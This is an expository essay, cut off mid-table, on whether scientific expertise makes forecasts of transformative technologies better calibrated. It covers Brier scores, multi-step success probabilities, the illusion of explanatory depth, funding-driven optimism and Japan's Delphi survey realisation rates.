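# Does scientific expertise reduce overconfidence in forecasts of transformative technology?

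## What the question means: expertise, caution and overconfidence

Transformative technologies are inventions that might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, such as advanced AI, molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom) or medicine that greatly lengthens human life. Scientists who read forecasts about these technologies often object that the forecasters would predict less boldly if they knew how complicated the biology, chemistry or policy is. This objection rests on the disputed claim that close knowledge of a science makes people less overconfident about revolutionary technology.

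An exchange from 2011 illustrates the claim. Inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted that nanobots, robots small enough to travel through capillaries, would create virtual reality inside the brain by the late 2020s, and that people would be able to copy their minds into computers by the late 2030s. In *The Singularity is Far*, Linden (2011), a working neuroscientist, replied that data about the brain grow exponentially but understanding of it grows only linearly. He expected science to explain the brain eventually and disputed only Kurzweil's timetable, which he thought was too early. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* contrasts computer specialists, who tend to believe in such scenarios, with specialists in real brains, who find them laughably naive. Drug makers now respond similarly to AI companies. Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease.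 Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It* quotes Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who called it "complete BS" when a technology leader told him that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years.

### Caution, calibration and accuracy

The claim conflates caution, calibration and accuracy, which do not always go together. Caution means giving later dates or lower probabilities for a technological change. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Accuracy means that forecasts are close to the outcomes, which requires the forecaster to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not. Linden's essay is plainly cautious, but it contains no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration.

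The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. Brier (1950) devised the measure for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those used here.

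Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed, and a little algebra shows why this one works. Suppose that events of some kind happen with frequency q, and that a forecaster gives each of them the probability p. The average score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Raising or lowering the number from there, whether to sound bold or cautious, makes the expected score worse.

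*Schadenfreude versus optimism in drug development* points out that a person who predicts that any given drug will fail will be right about 90% of the time. As an illustration, suppose that four forecasters judge 100 drugs in advance, and 10 of the drugs succeed.

| Forecast | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every drug | Poor: too hopeful | 0.130 |
| 10% for every drug | Exact | 0.090 |
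| 1% for every drug | Poor: too gloomy | 0.098 |
| 50% for 20 drugs, 10 of which succeed; 0% for the other 80 | Exact | 0.050 |

Lowering a forecast from 30% to 10% makes it more cautious and improves the score, but lowering it further to 1% makes the score worse, because successes then come ten times as often as forecast. So if scientific training simply lowers people's probabilities, it will help those who started too high and harm those who started too low. The forecaster who gives 10% to everything is perfectly calibrated but has used only the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past, and has no idea which drugs will work. The one who sorts the drugs has a different kind of knowledge, presumably the kind specialists hope to contribute. Brier made the same point about rain when he wrote that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not suffice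 to make forecasts useful, since the most useful ones lie near 0 or 1.

### Overconfidence in two directions

Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's accuracy warrants, whether that something will happen or that it will not. A futurist who gives 90% to an event that then fails to happen gets a Brier score of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A sceptic who gives 5% to an event that does happen gets (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, which is slightly worse. Similarly, a scientist who is 95% sure that a technology will not arrive before 2070 has given a 5% probability that it will.

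This symmetry is easy to miss because "not for fifty years" sounds modest. In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew two years later. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay that collects such cases, suggests that he saw no way to solve the problem and mistook his own lack of knowledge for evidence that the solution was far off. The essay originally called present-day scientists overconfident on similar grounds, but a footnote rightly withdraws that claim. If someone assigns a 5% probability to each of many events, about one in twenty should happen, so a single miss proves nothing about calibration. Judging calibration requires a set of forecasts, including the sceptical ones that came true.

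The essay's remaining argument is that a person cannot consistently claim to know little about the future and also confidently rule out early arrival, since ignorance should widen the range of dates at both ends. That seems correct, but it has less force against a critic who knows of a definite obstacle. Linden's essay contains both kinds of objection. He argues that a nanobot seven microns across could hardly move through brain tissue without wrecking it, because the gaps between cells are minuscule. This is specific knowledge that can justify a low probability for a near date. He also argues that key insights about the brain have come slowly and that its long-standing mysteries remain. That supports doubt about Kurzweil's dates, but on its own it supports equal doubt about any other confident date.

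Overconfidence about quantities and dates usually takes the form of ranges that are too narrow. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, called this overprecision and distinguished it from overestimation, which is thinking that one has done better than one has, and overplacement, which is wrongly thinking that one is better than other people. These faults need not occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores yet believe they have done worse than others. A scientist may therefore be modest about their standing among colleagues and still give far too narrow a range for when a technology will arrive.

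Psychologists measure overprecision by the hit rate, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. For example, they ask respondents for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Over many such questions, a well-calibrated person would have a hit rate of 90%, but the rate was below 50% in the studies that Moore and Healy cite. Part of the error comes from how the question is asked. According to research that *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes, ranges of which people are 80% sure typically contain the true value 30 to 40% of the time, and the rate rises to nearly 60% when people work out the low and high ends in separate steps. A comparison of specialists with other forecasters is therefore fair only if both groups answered the same question in the same form.

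A forecast can give cautiously late dates and still be far too precise. A biologist who is 90% sure that radical life extension will arrive between 2090 and 2100 leaves only a 10% chance that it will arrive earlier, later or never. Knowledge can also improve the centre of a range without making the range wide enough. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found that experts' ranges were better centred than novices' but about equally overconfident.

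### Expertise in what?

"Expert", like "overconfident", is an ambiguous word. In *Are experts overconfident?*, Sanchez and Dunning (2023) reviewed the research and found that researchers had identified experts in three ways: by experience (time spent on the task), by knowledge (measured by a test), and by title (a job or professional degree). Whether experts are overconfident depends partly on which definition a study uses. Linden qualifies by title, as a professor of neuroscience and the chief editor of a journal in the field, and by experience, with 28 years of research on the cellular basis of memory, but neither qualification is a record of forecasting. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler emphasize reproducible superior performance, because a single success may be luck. They also warn that people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with how well they then perform.

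Knowing a subject well is different from knowing the limits of that knowledge. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested this in climate science, psychological statistics and investment by comparing people's confidence when they chose correctly with their confidence when they chose wrongly. Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall, which supports the scientists' claim. But Han and Dunning also concluded that expertise seems to make people surer of what they know while it "conceals awareness of what one does not know" (quoted in Barksdale, *The Overconfidence Game*). The second finding may matter more for forecasts of new technology, because so much of what decides the outcome is still unknown to everybody.

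A forecast can also call for expertise in more than one field. Suppose the question is whether, by 2030, an AI system will be able to diagnose a failed virology experiment as reliably as a trained virologist can. The virologist knows how much of that skill comes from handling cell cultures and how little of it anyone writes down. The AI researcher knows how quickly AI systems have improved on comparable tasks and what tends to hold them back. A specialist is a person with advanced training or working experience in the field that the forecast is about, and a generalist is a forecaster without such training. Each of these two people is a specialist on one half of the question and a generalist on the other. If the virologist says 10% and the AI researcher says 70%, it is not obvious which forecast to treat as the expert one. Kurzweil and Linden differed in much the same way, since Kurzweil reasoned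 from computers and scanners and Linden from neurons.

### Superforecasters and Delphi surveys

Part of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score them afterwards. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers have chosen for their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers began this practice in a competition run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, selecting roughly the most accurate 2% of their volunteers each year. Most of the questions concerned world politics and economics and had answers within about a year. Superforecasters have therefore shown skill at short-range forecasting, and it is an open question how much of that skill carries over to technologies that may be decades away.

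In a Delphi survey, a method that RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s, a panel of experts answers questions in repeated rounds and sees the previous round's answers each time. Members usually stay anonymous so that they can change their minds without embarrassment. Their answers tend to converge, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. A panel whose forecasts narrow from 2035–2090 to 2055–2065 has become more precise, but whether it has become better calibrated depends on when the technology arrives. If all the members come from one field, they may have converged on an error common in that field.

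### The four positions

There are four positions in this dispute. The first is the scientists' own claim that specialists know the obstacles in detail, which makes them more cautious and better calibrated than futurists. The second is that specialists oversell their own fields because they have chosen to work in them, believe in them and need money for them. The third is that specialists are too cautious, and declare things impossible or remote with more certainty than the record supports. The fourth is that forecasting skill, which means using base rates, thinking in probabilities and learning from scored mistakes, matters more than knowledge of the subject.

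The four positions address more than one question. The scientists and the critics who think specialists are too sure of limits agree about how specialists behave. They disagree about whether the evidence justifies that behaviour, which only outcomes can show. Critics who say specialists oversell disagree about the behaviour itself, and a survey could in principle test their claim long before any technology arrives. More than one of the four positions could be true, in different fields or over different periods. For example, a gene therapist might promise too much for the next five years of gene therapy and expect too little of the next fifty.

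## The case that knowing the details makes forecasters cautious

Scientists who think that futurists predict too boldly can point to particular things that people learn by working in a field, and that bear on how soon a technology can arrive. Suppose that a futurist forecasts a gene therapy that slows ageing. An outsider might see three steps: find the right gene, alter it, and sell the treatment. A specialist might list ten:

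1. Find a gene whose alteration slows ageing in mice.
2. Show that the effect also occurs in animals that live longer.
3. Build a carrier that delivers the altered gene to enough of the body's cells.
4. Stop the immune system from destroying the carrier.
5. Show that the treatment does not cause cancer or other serious harm.
6. Manufacture it in large amounts without losing quality.
7. Find a measurement that reveals slower ageing within a few years.
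8. Persuade enough healthy people to join a trial.
9. Show in the trial that the treatment works in humans.
10. Win approval from regulators.

Outsiders who leave steps out of a forecast in effect give each one a probability of 100%, even if they don't think those steps are easy.

Specialists also know that published methods leave out much of the skill an experiment requires. A method may list the temperatures and quantities but not small judgements, such as whether a batch of cells looks healthy enough to use. Someone who has spent months failing to repeat a published result will not assume that every competent laboratory can do what one laboratory has done. Specialists know how long the work takes, too. Mice live for two or three years, so an experiment on their whole lifespan takes about that long, and human trials and approvals add years more. A specialist with twenty years in the field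 has also watched many ideas fail that once looked as promising as the current one, which gives them a rough base rate. Outsiders lack that base rate because they mostly hear about ideas while they are still promising, since a discovery makes news and its abandonment usually does not.

### The arithmetic of many steps

If each of the ten steps has an 80% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

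0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. An outsider who gave the same 80% to three steps would have arrived at 51%. The two people agree about every step that both of them considered, so the whole difference comes from the seven steps that the outsider overlooked. This is the best argument for the scientists' view, because it shows how ignorance of detail can produce boldness even in a person who is sensible about each step.

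But the 11% depends on several assumptions, and the answer changes a great deal without them. One assumption is that there is only one route to the goal. If three independent routes exist, each with ten steps at 80%, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.107)³ ≈ 0.29

Another assumption is that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. The forecaster should instead multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first has succeeded, and so on. Suppose there is an even chance that human ageing is fairly simple. If it is, each step has a 95% chance of success, and if not, each has a 65% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed rises from 11% to 31%. After nine successes, ageing is very probably simple, and the tenth step has about a 94% chance of success.

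| Assumptions (each step has an 80% chance overall) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One route, ten independent steps | 11% |
| Three independent routes | 29% |
| Three routes that share their first five steps | 23% |
| One route, with steps that depend on whether ageing is simple | 31% |
| Three routes, all of which depend on whether ageing is simple | 49% |
| One route, with steps that all succeed or all fail together | 80% |

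Success is more likely if steps on the same route tend to succeed together, but less likely if one obstacle can block several routes. If all three routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would fall from 29% to 11%, the same as for a single route.

The calculation also treats failure as final, but researchers often try again. Suppose that each attempt at a step takes two years and has an 80% chance of success, and that researchers repeat a step until it works before they start the next. The earliest possible arrival is then 20 years away, and the chance of meeting that schedule is the same 11% as before. The chance of arrival rises to 56% within 24 years and 94% within 30. The obstacles that make the earliest date unlikely therefore leave eventual success very likely, provided that the failures come from mistakes or bad luck and not from a fact of nature that no number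 of attempts will change.

The many-steps argument supports scepticism about early dates better than scepticism about whether a technology will ever arrive. It is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Ten independent steps at 90% each give a 35% chance that all succeed, while ten at 70% give about 3%. A critic can lower the result further by dividing the work into more steps, since twenty at 80% give about 1%. If a specialist splits one 80% step into two equal and independent halves, each half should get about 89%, but it is easy to forget this and assign 80% again. Besides knowing the steps, the specialist must therefore judge how likely each one is, whether they tend to succeed or fail together, and what other routes there are.

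### The certainty trough

If close knowledge makes people cautious, those who produce scientific knowledge should be less sure of it than those who only use it. Sociologist Donald MacKenzie described such a pattern in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). In his account, the people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain, because they know the assumptions and awkward results behind it. People one step away, who are committed to the technology and use the knowledge without producing it, are the most certain. The "trough" is this dip in uncertainty. People further off, who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology, are uncertain again. MacKenzie called it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant people fear it.

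MacKenzie had studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles, where an accuracy figure might look like a plain fact to an official who relied on the missiles, but not to the engineers who had worked it out from tests. A futurist who bases a forecast on published laboratory results resembles that official. The pattern fits the scientists' complaint but only partly supports it. MacKenzie offered the pattern as a schematic summary of several studies, not a measured curve, and it concerns confidence in existing technologies. He also included hostile outsiders among the doubters, so doubt alone is not evidence of close knowledge.

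In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the pattern after interviewing climate modellers, who build large computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans, and observing them at work. She found it hard to divide them into producers and users, because several groups contribute to a model, each relying on parts made by others. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some of the users at noticing their models' shortcomings. If she is right, working closely with a model can lead people to overlook its flaws, even though it can also make them more cautious.

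Her first point matters for forecasts that draw on several fields. Linden produced knowledge about neurons, but he, like Kurzweil, was a user of other people's knowledge about engineering tiny robots. A scientist may therefore have a producer's doubts about the part of a forecast in their own field, and a committed user's confidence or an outsider's suspicion about the rest.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

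Psychologists have tested more directly whether people overlook the details of how things work. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how everyday things work far better than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required real understanding of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower when asked again.

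*The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021) describes in detail the 12 studies that Rozenblit and Keil ran. The illusion was strong for devices and for natural processes such as earthquakes. People judged their own knowledge more accurately for facts, the plots of films, and procedures such as baking biscuits. Participants said they would be least embarrassed to admit ignorance of devices, yet they overestimated their knowledge of devices most, which suggests that they were not simply boasting. The basic finding has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies (with plans filed in advance) with 607 participants in total.

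People seem to overestimate their understanding partly because they confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works and wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves carry the sound. People also seem to borrow confidence from experts. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb that Yılmaz recounts, participants claimed to understand newly discovered natural phenomena better when they were told that scientists understood them. The effect disappeared when participants learned that they could not access the scientists' explanations. A reader of popular neuroscience could easily make the same mistake and think the brain is better understood, and so easier to copy, than it is.

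People can use something for years and still have the illusion if they never have to explain how it works. In a study by Rebecca Lawson that Yılmaz also describes, participants had to add the missing parts, such as the chain, to drawings of a bicycle. Almost half got it wrong, and expert cyclists did no better than other people. Cyclists are, in MacKenzie's terms, users of bicycles. This suggests that someone who works with AI systems every day may still have little idea what it would take to build a better one.

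These experiments support the scientists' claim that outsiders miss the complexity of mechanisms, but they give less support to the claim that specialists see their own field clearly. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil tested whether expertise improves people's judgement of how well they can explain things. They found that it raised confidence across many topics, and that people were surprised by the limits of their explanations when they gave them. Better-educated people judged themselves accurately on subjects they had learned about through everyday life, but overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study. Fisher and Keil defined expertise by college major, as Yılmaz points out, and a biology graduate knows much less biology than a working biologist. Still, their result agrees with Han and Dunning's conclusion that expertise can keep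 people from noticing what they do not know.

### Does explaining a mechanism moderate opinions?

The scientists' argument also requires that people who discover they understand a subject poorly become less sure of their conclusions about it. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported evidence for this in political opinion. They asked 198 US residents, recruited online, about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated their understanding of the policies from 1 to 7, explained step by step how two of them would work, and then rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

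Opinions also became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a 7-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor", so scores could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Since some of them might have felt obliged to moderate their opinions after a poor explanation, the researchers asked the other 111 for their opinions only after explaining. This group averaged 1.19. People whose rated understanding fell more tended to be less certain, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

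In a second experiment, with 112 participants, Fernbach and colleagues compared people who explained how a policy works with people who listed reasons for their opinion of it. Only explaining moderated opinions. The researchers suggested that explaining a policy forces people to confront their ignorance, whereas they can base reasons on values or hearsay. In a third experiment, 92 participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the policy. Among those with the most extreme opinions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

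The effects on opinion were small from the start. A fall of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 3 is slight, and in the second experiment the difference in moderation between explaining and listing reasons lay right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed:

| Researchers | Participants | Rated understanding after explaining | Extremity of opinion after explaining |
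|---|---|---|---|
| Fernbach and colleagues, experiment 1 | 198 | Fell | Fell slightly |
| Fernbach and colleagues, experiment 2 | 112 | Fell more than after listing reasons | Fell more than after listing reasons |
| Crawford and Ruscio | 306, 405 and 343 | Fell | No reliable change |
| Yılmaz | 241 and 250 | No greater fall than after listing reasons | No greater fall than after listing reasons |
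| Walker and colleagues | 5,139 | – | Higher |

The most direct test came from Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. They repeated the second experiment twice and the third once, with several times as many participants as the originals, and preregistered all three studies. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their opinions became no more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed the older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2023), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that Hong Kong citizens who had explained their understanding of a policy held more extreme opinions, the opposite of the original effect. Hong Kong had recently been through a severe political conflict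 and the policies were more controversial, so this result may not apply elsewhere. Still, the combined evidence makes the moderating effect hard to rely on. The fall in rated understanding is much better established, although Yılmaz did not find that explaining a policy lowered people's ratings more than listing reasons did.

This pattern weakens an important part of the scientists' argument. People can apparently learn that they do not understand how something works without changing their opinion of it. But an opinion about a tax can rest on values that learning how the tax works would not change, whereas a forecast is supposed to depend only on what will happen. Explaining how something works might therefore affect forecasts more than it affects political opinions.

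If explaining a forecast in detail made it more moderate, the effect might not be the one scientists expect. A moderate opinion lies near the middle of the scale, and a similar move towards 50% would lower a bold futurist's probability but raise a firm sceptic's. Scientists who want futurists to explain exactly how a nanobot would pass through brain tissue should therefore also explain exactly what would prevent it and for how long.

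None of these experiments asked participants for probabilities of events whose outcomes were later known, so they provide no evidence about calibration. A closer test would randomly assign forecasters either to write out every step towards a technological milestone or to list reasons why it might or might not be reached. All would then estimate the probability of reaching the milestone by a set date, and researchers would calculate Brier scores once that date arrived. The milestones would have to be modest, such as a particular clinical trial starting within a year, so the test would not show whether any benefit extends to forecasts about 2060.

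### Does study cause caution, or do cautious people study?

A survey finding that biologists are more cautious about radical life extension than the public would not show that learning biology made them cautious, because cautious people may be more likely to become biologists. Suppose half of a group of students give the technology a 20% chance by 2070 and half give it 60%, for an average of 40%. If the cautious students are three times as likely to become biologists, the biologists will average 30% even if nobody changes their mind.

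Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who expect a field to change the world have a good reason to spend a career in it, and those who lose faith may leave. Training could then make every student more cautious and still leave the profession more hopeful than the public. The scientists who publish replies to futurists are further self-selected, since a neuroscientist who found Kurzweil's dates plausible had less reason to write an essay about them. Their essays are therefore weak evidence of what the average specialist believes.

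The experiments on explanation avoid this problem when they assign people to tasks at random, but those tasks take only minutes, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to take a doctorate. Studies that compare people with different amounts of education do have the problem, and Yılmaz raises it as an objection to Fisher and Keil's study. Graduates may judge their own knowledge better because university taught them to, or because people with greater cognitive ability or a more analytic style of thinking are more likely to go to university.

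Researchers could help test whether training makes scientists cautious by collecting forecasts from the same students at the beginning and end of their training, and by following those who drop out. They could also compare scientists' forecasts inside and outside their own fields. Scientists who are cautious by temperament should be cautious about everything, while those whose caution comes from knowing the obstacles should be bolder about subjects where the obstacles are unfamiliar. But training could also produce caution in every field. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one phenomenon can also expose the illusion of understanding an unrelated one. If years of laboratory work have a similar effect, a biologist may have learned from studying cells to be careful about economics.

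A government that wants good forecasts can consult cautious specialists whatever made them cautious, provided their forecasts prove well calibrated. But the source of their caution matters to the scientists' objection, which is that futurists would predict less boldly if they knew more biology. If caution comes mainly from temperament, a futurist could study biology for years and still predict the same dates.

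## The case that specialists are too optimistic about their own fields

Specialists know the obstacles in their field, but most also have a stake in overcoming them. A gene therapist may have spent twenty years on a treatment, may need a grant to continue, and probably chose the field because it looked promising. Any of these could lead the therapist to expect success too soon, even while knowing that many steps remain.

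### Where the optimism might come from

People tend to picture their own work going well and to underestimate how long it will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Specialists who forecast the future of their field are partly forecasting their own projects. They also hear about promising results and untried ideas before anyone else, so they have reasons for hope that outsiders lack.

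Competition for funding can make forecasts too optimistic even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose a treatment will take 15 years to develop, and ten teams honestly estimate the time at 6, 8, 10 and so on up to 24 years. Their estimates average 15 years, which is right. If a funder supports the three teams with the shortest estimates, the funded teams expect success in 8 years on average. A journalist who interviews only those teams will hear forecasts that are, on average, seven years too short.

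Some governments collect forecasts to decide what to fund. The UK launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994, and POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, said it aimed to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and quality of life. Experts who took part therefore had a reason to present their own fields as close to producing practical benefits.

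It is hard to tell from errors alone whether forecasters have fooled themselves or are exaggerating to win approval. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes how planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested explanations for inaccurate project forecasts. If poor data or models were the cause, the errors should average about zero. The actual average differed significantly from zero, which indicates bias. But self-deception and deliberate exaggeration would both push forecasts in the same direction.

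Optimists may also be more likely to enter a field. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, looked for this effect in public predictions of when AI will reach human level. Researchers who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, typically gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, and futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers. This order partly supports both sides, since the specialists were more optimistic than the outsiders but less optimistic than the futurists. The samples were small, with only six futurists and six outsiders among the statements made since 2000.

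AI Impacts concluded that AI experts probably expect human-level AI too early, by something like decades. But it acknowledged that the people closest to the problem might give earlier dates than others because they know more. Either way, selection affects which forecasts the public hears. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, so an average of published forecasts mostly reflects the views of people who chose to work on AI.

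Finally, a specialist may know the laboratory work well but not how a technology gets from there into ordinary use. In *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) addressed this by asking experts both when a technology would exist somewhere in the world and when people in Japan would be able to use it. According to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, the experts expected a drug that prevents cancer from spreading to exist by 2023 but to reach general clinical use only by 2032. For cheap, efficient thin-film solar cells, the dates were 2019 and 2027. A scientist who gives only the first date can lead listeners to expect ordinary use eight or nine years too early, even when the scientist is right about the science.

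### Self-rated experts in Delphi surveys

Delphi surveys often ask people to rate their own knowledge of each topic, so researchers can compare specialists with less specialised respondents. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) did this with a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. He found that the more people claimed to know about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in academia or public administration.

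If knowledge alone made people optimistic, business and academic experts who rate their own knowledge equally should give similar answers. The business experts are more optimistic, which suggests that involvement or money also matters, although they may know of products that academics have not heard about.

Tichy blamed the bias on experts' involvement and said they underestimate how hard it is to put innovations into practice and get people to adopt them. The second explanation fits his finding that the bias was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. Those innovations require little new science, so most of the delay probably comes from persuading people to change what they do, and technical knowledge is of little help in predicting how long that will take.

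One objection is that self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise. Confident people may rate themselves highly and also expect technologies to arrive early, which would produce Tichy's correlation even if knowledge had no effect. Larrick and Feiler warn that people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their performance. *Delphi Critique* (1975) argued that Delphi researchers define "expert" loosely and that experts' and laypeople's answers are mostly indistinguishable. Tichy defended self-rating as an appropriate way to select experts. The objection is weaker against his comparison between business and academia, because both groups had given themselves the same rating, but confident people may be more likely to go into business. Organisers could settle much of this by also giving respondents a short knowledge test.

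Tichy's evidence is also limited because many of the dates in the two surveys were still in the future when he wrote. He could show that self-rated experts were more optimistic than other respondents, but in most cases he could not show that events had proved them wrong.

Tichy recommended panels that mix experts of different grades and from different kinds of employer. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, found nearly the opposite for Japan's fifth survey, whose respondents included both specialists and people with less expertise. They concluded that groups consisting only of experts would make the survey more reliable. But most of the survey's forecast dates were still in the future in 1997, so they could hardly have measured reliability by whether the forecasts came true. The two recommendations can both be sound if specialists answer more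 consistently than other people and also share a bias.

A Korean study, *An Analysis of the Reliability of Technology Forecasting Outcomes* (Yoon and Lee, 1998), similarly found that panellists with high expertise were more confident in their answers, while those with low expertise converged more. Specialists who keep to their answers can stop a panel from following a mistaken majority, but they can also persist in their own errors.

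### Fifty years of Japanese forecasts

Japan has the best record for checking specialists' forecasts against events, because its government has run a large Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Each survey asks experts when they expect hundreds of developments, or "topics", over the next thirty years. The first had 644 topics and the fifth had 1,149. Panels of experts have since judged whether the topics came true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the results about twenty years after each survey:

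| Survey | Year judged | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In the first survey, 28% of topics were judged "realised", meaning that the development happened as described, and 64% were judged at least "partly realised", so the success rate depends on whether partial realisations count. Yokoo explains that "partly realised" includes topics of which only some parts came true, and topics that came true from some points of view but not from all. This category is generous. In 2009 the panels judged that "gene therapy will become practically applicable to many gene-defect diseases" was partly realised, seven years ahead of its forecast date, although no regulator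 in Europe or the United States had yet approved a gene therapy. The judges were also specialists, so any tendency to be hopeful about their own fields could affect the verdicts as well as the forecasts.

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%, but the topics also changed, so the fall does not show that forecasters became worse. The institute classed 24% of the first survey's topics as short-term but less than 2% of the fifth's. Later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often rated them "partly realised".

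These rates do not measure calibration either. A topic forecast for 2015 should not count against the experts if it was still unrealised in 2009. Even when a topic arrives late, the forecast wasn't necessarily bad. The surveys report the median of the experts' dates, so if experts as a group are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, roughly half of all topics should arrive after their median dates. Yokoo notes that the assessors did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it is often difficult to say exactly when something was realised.

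Still, a rough check is possible for the fifth survey. Kuwahara (1993), in *A Consideration of Data Characteristics in the Technology Forecast*, reported that 79% of its topics had forecast dates from 2001 to 2010. Almost all of that period had passed when the panels judged the topics at the end of 2009. They found 10% of all topics fully realised, so even if every one of these came from the group due by 2010, no more than

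10 ÷ 79 ≈ 13%

of the group had fully arrived. This is far below one half and suggests strong optimism. But 68% of all topics were at least partly realised. Even if all of the other 21% of topics were among these, at least

(68 − 21) ÷ 79 ≈ 59%

of the group due by 2010 had arrived in some form, which would make the experts slightly too cautious. The verdict on their optimism therefore depends almost entirely on how the judges treat partial success. Forecasters could avoid much of this trouble by describing each development so precisely that it either happens or does not.

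Kuwahara also found that most respondents were only moderately specialized in the topics they answered. The Japanese record therefore reflects the views of well-informed scientists and engineers in general more than those of leading specialists forecasting their own work. Repeating the questions seems to temper their answers a little. NISTEP found that a second round moved the forecast date two or three years later for about 20% of topics. The range of answers narrowed for about half of them, although closer agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. NISTEP also found only small differences between Japanese and German forecast years, although the two countries rated the importance of some technologies very differently.

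In a later reassessment, assessors judged about 70% of topics realised or partly realised, nearly the same overall figure as before. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including 147 from the fifth that earlier judges had called unrealised. The assessors first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then surveyed experts about topics they could not settle that way, and finally consulted experts with experience of such forecasts.

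### Life sciences in the Japanese surveys

The results for the life sciences are the most relevant to scientists who criticise futurists about biology, and they contain striking errors in both directions. The experts were repeatedly too optimistic about preventing the spread of cancer:

| Survey | Forecast date for preventing the spread of cancer |
|---|---|
| Second (1977) | 1993 |
| Third (1982) | 1999 or 2003 |
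| Fourth (1987) | 2002 or 2005 |
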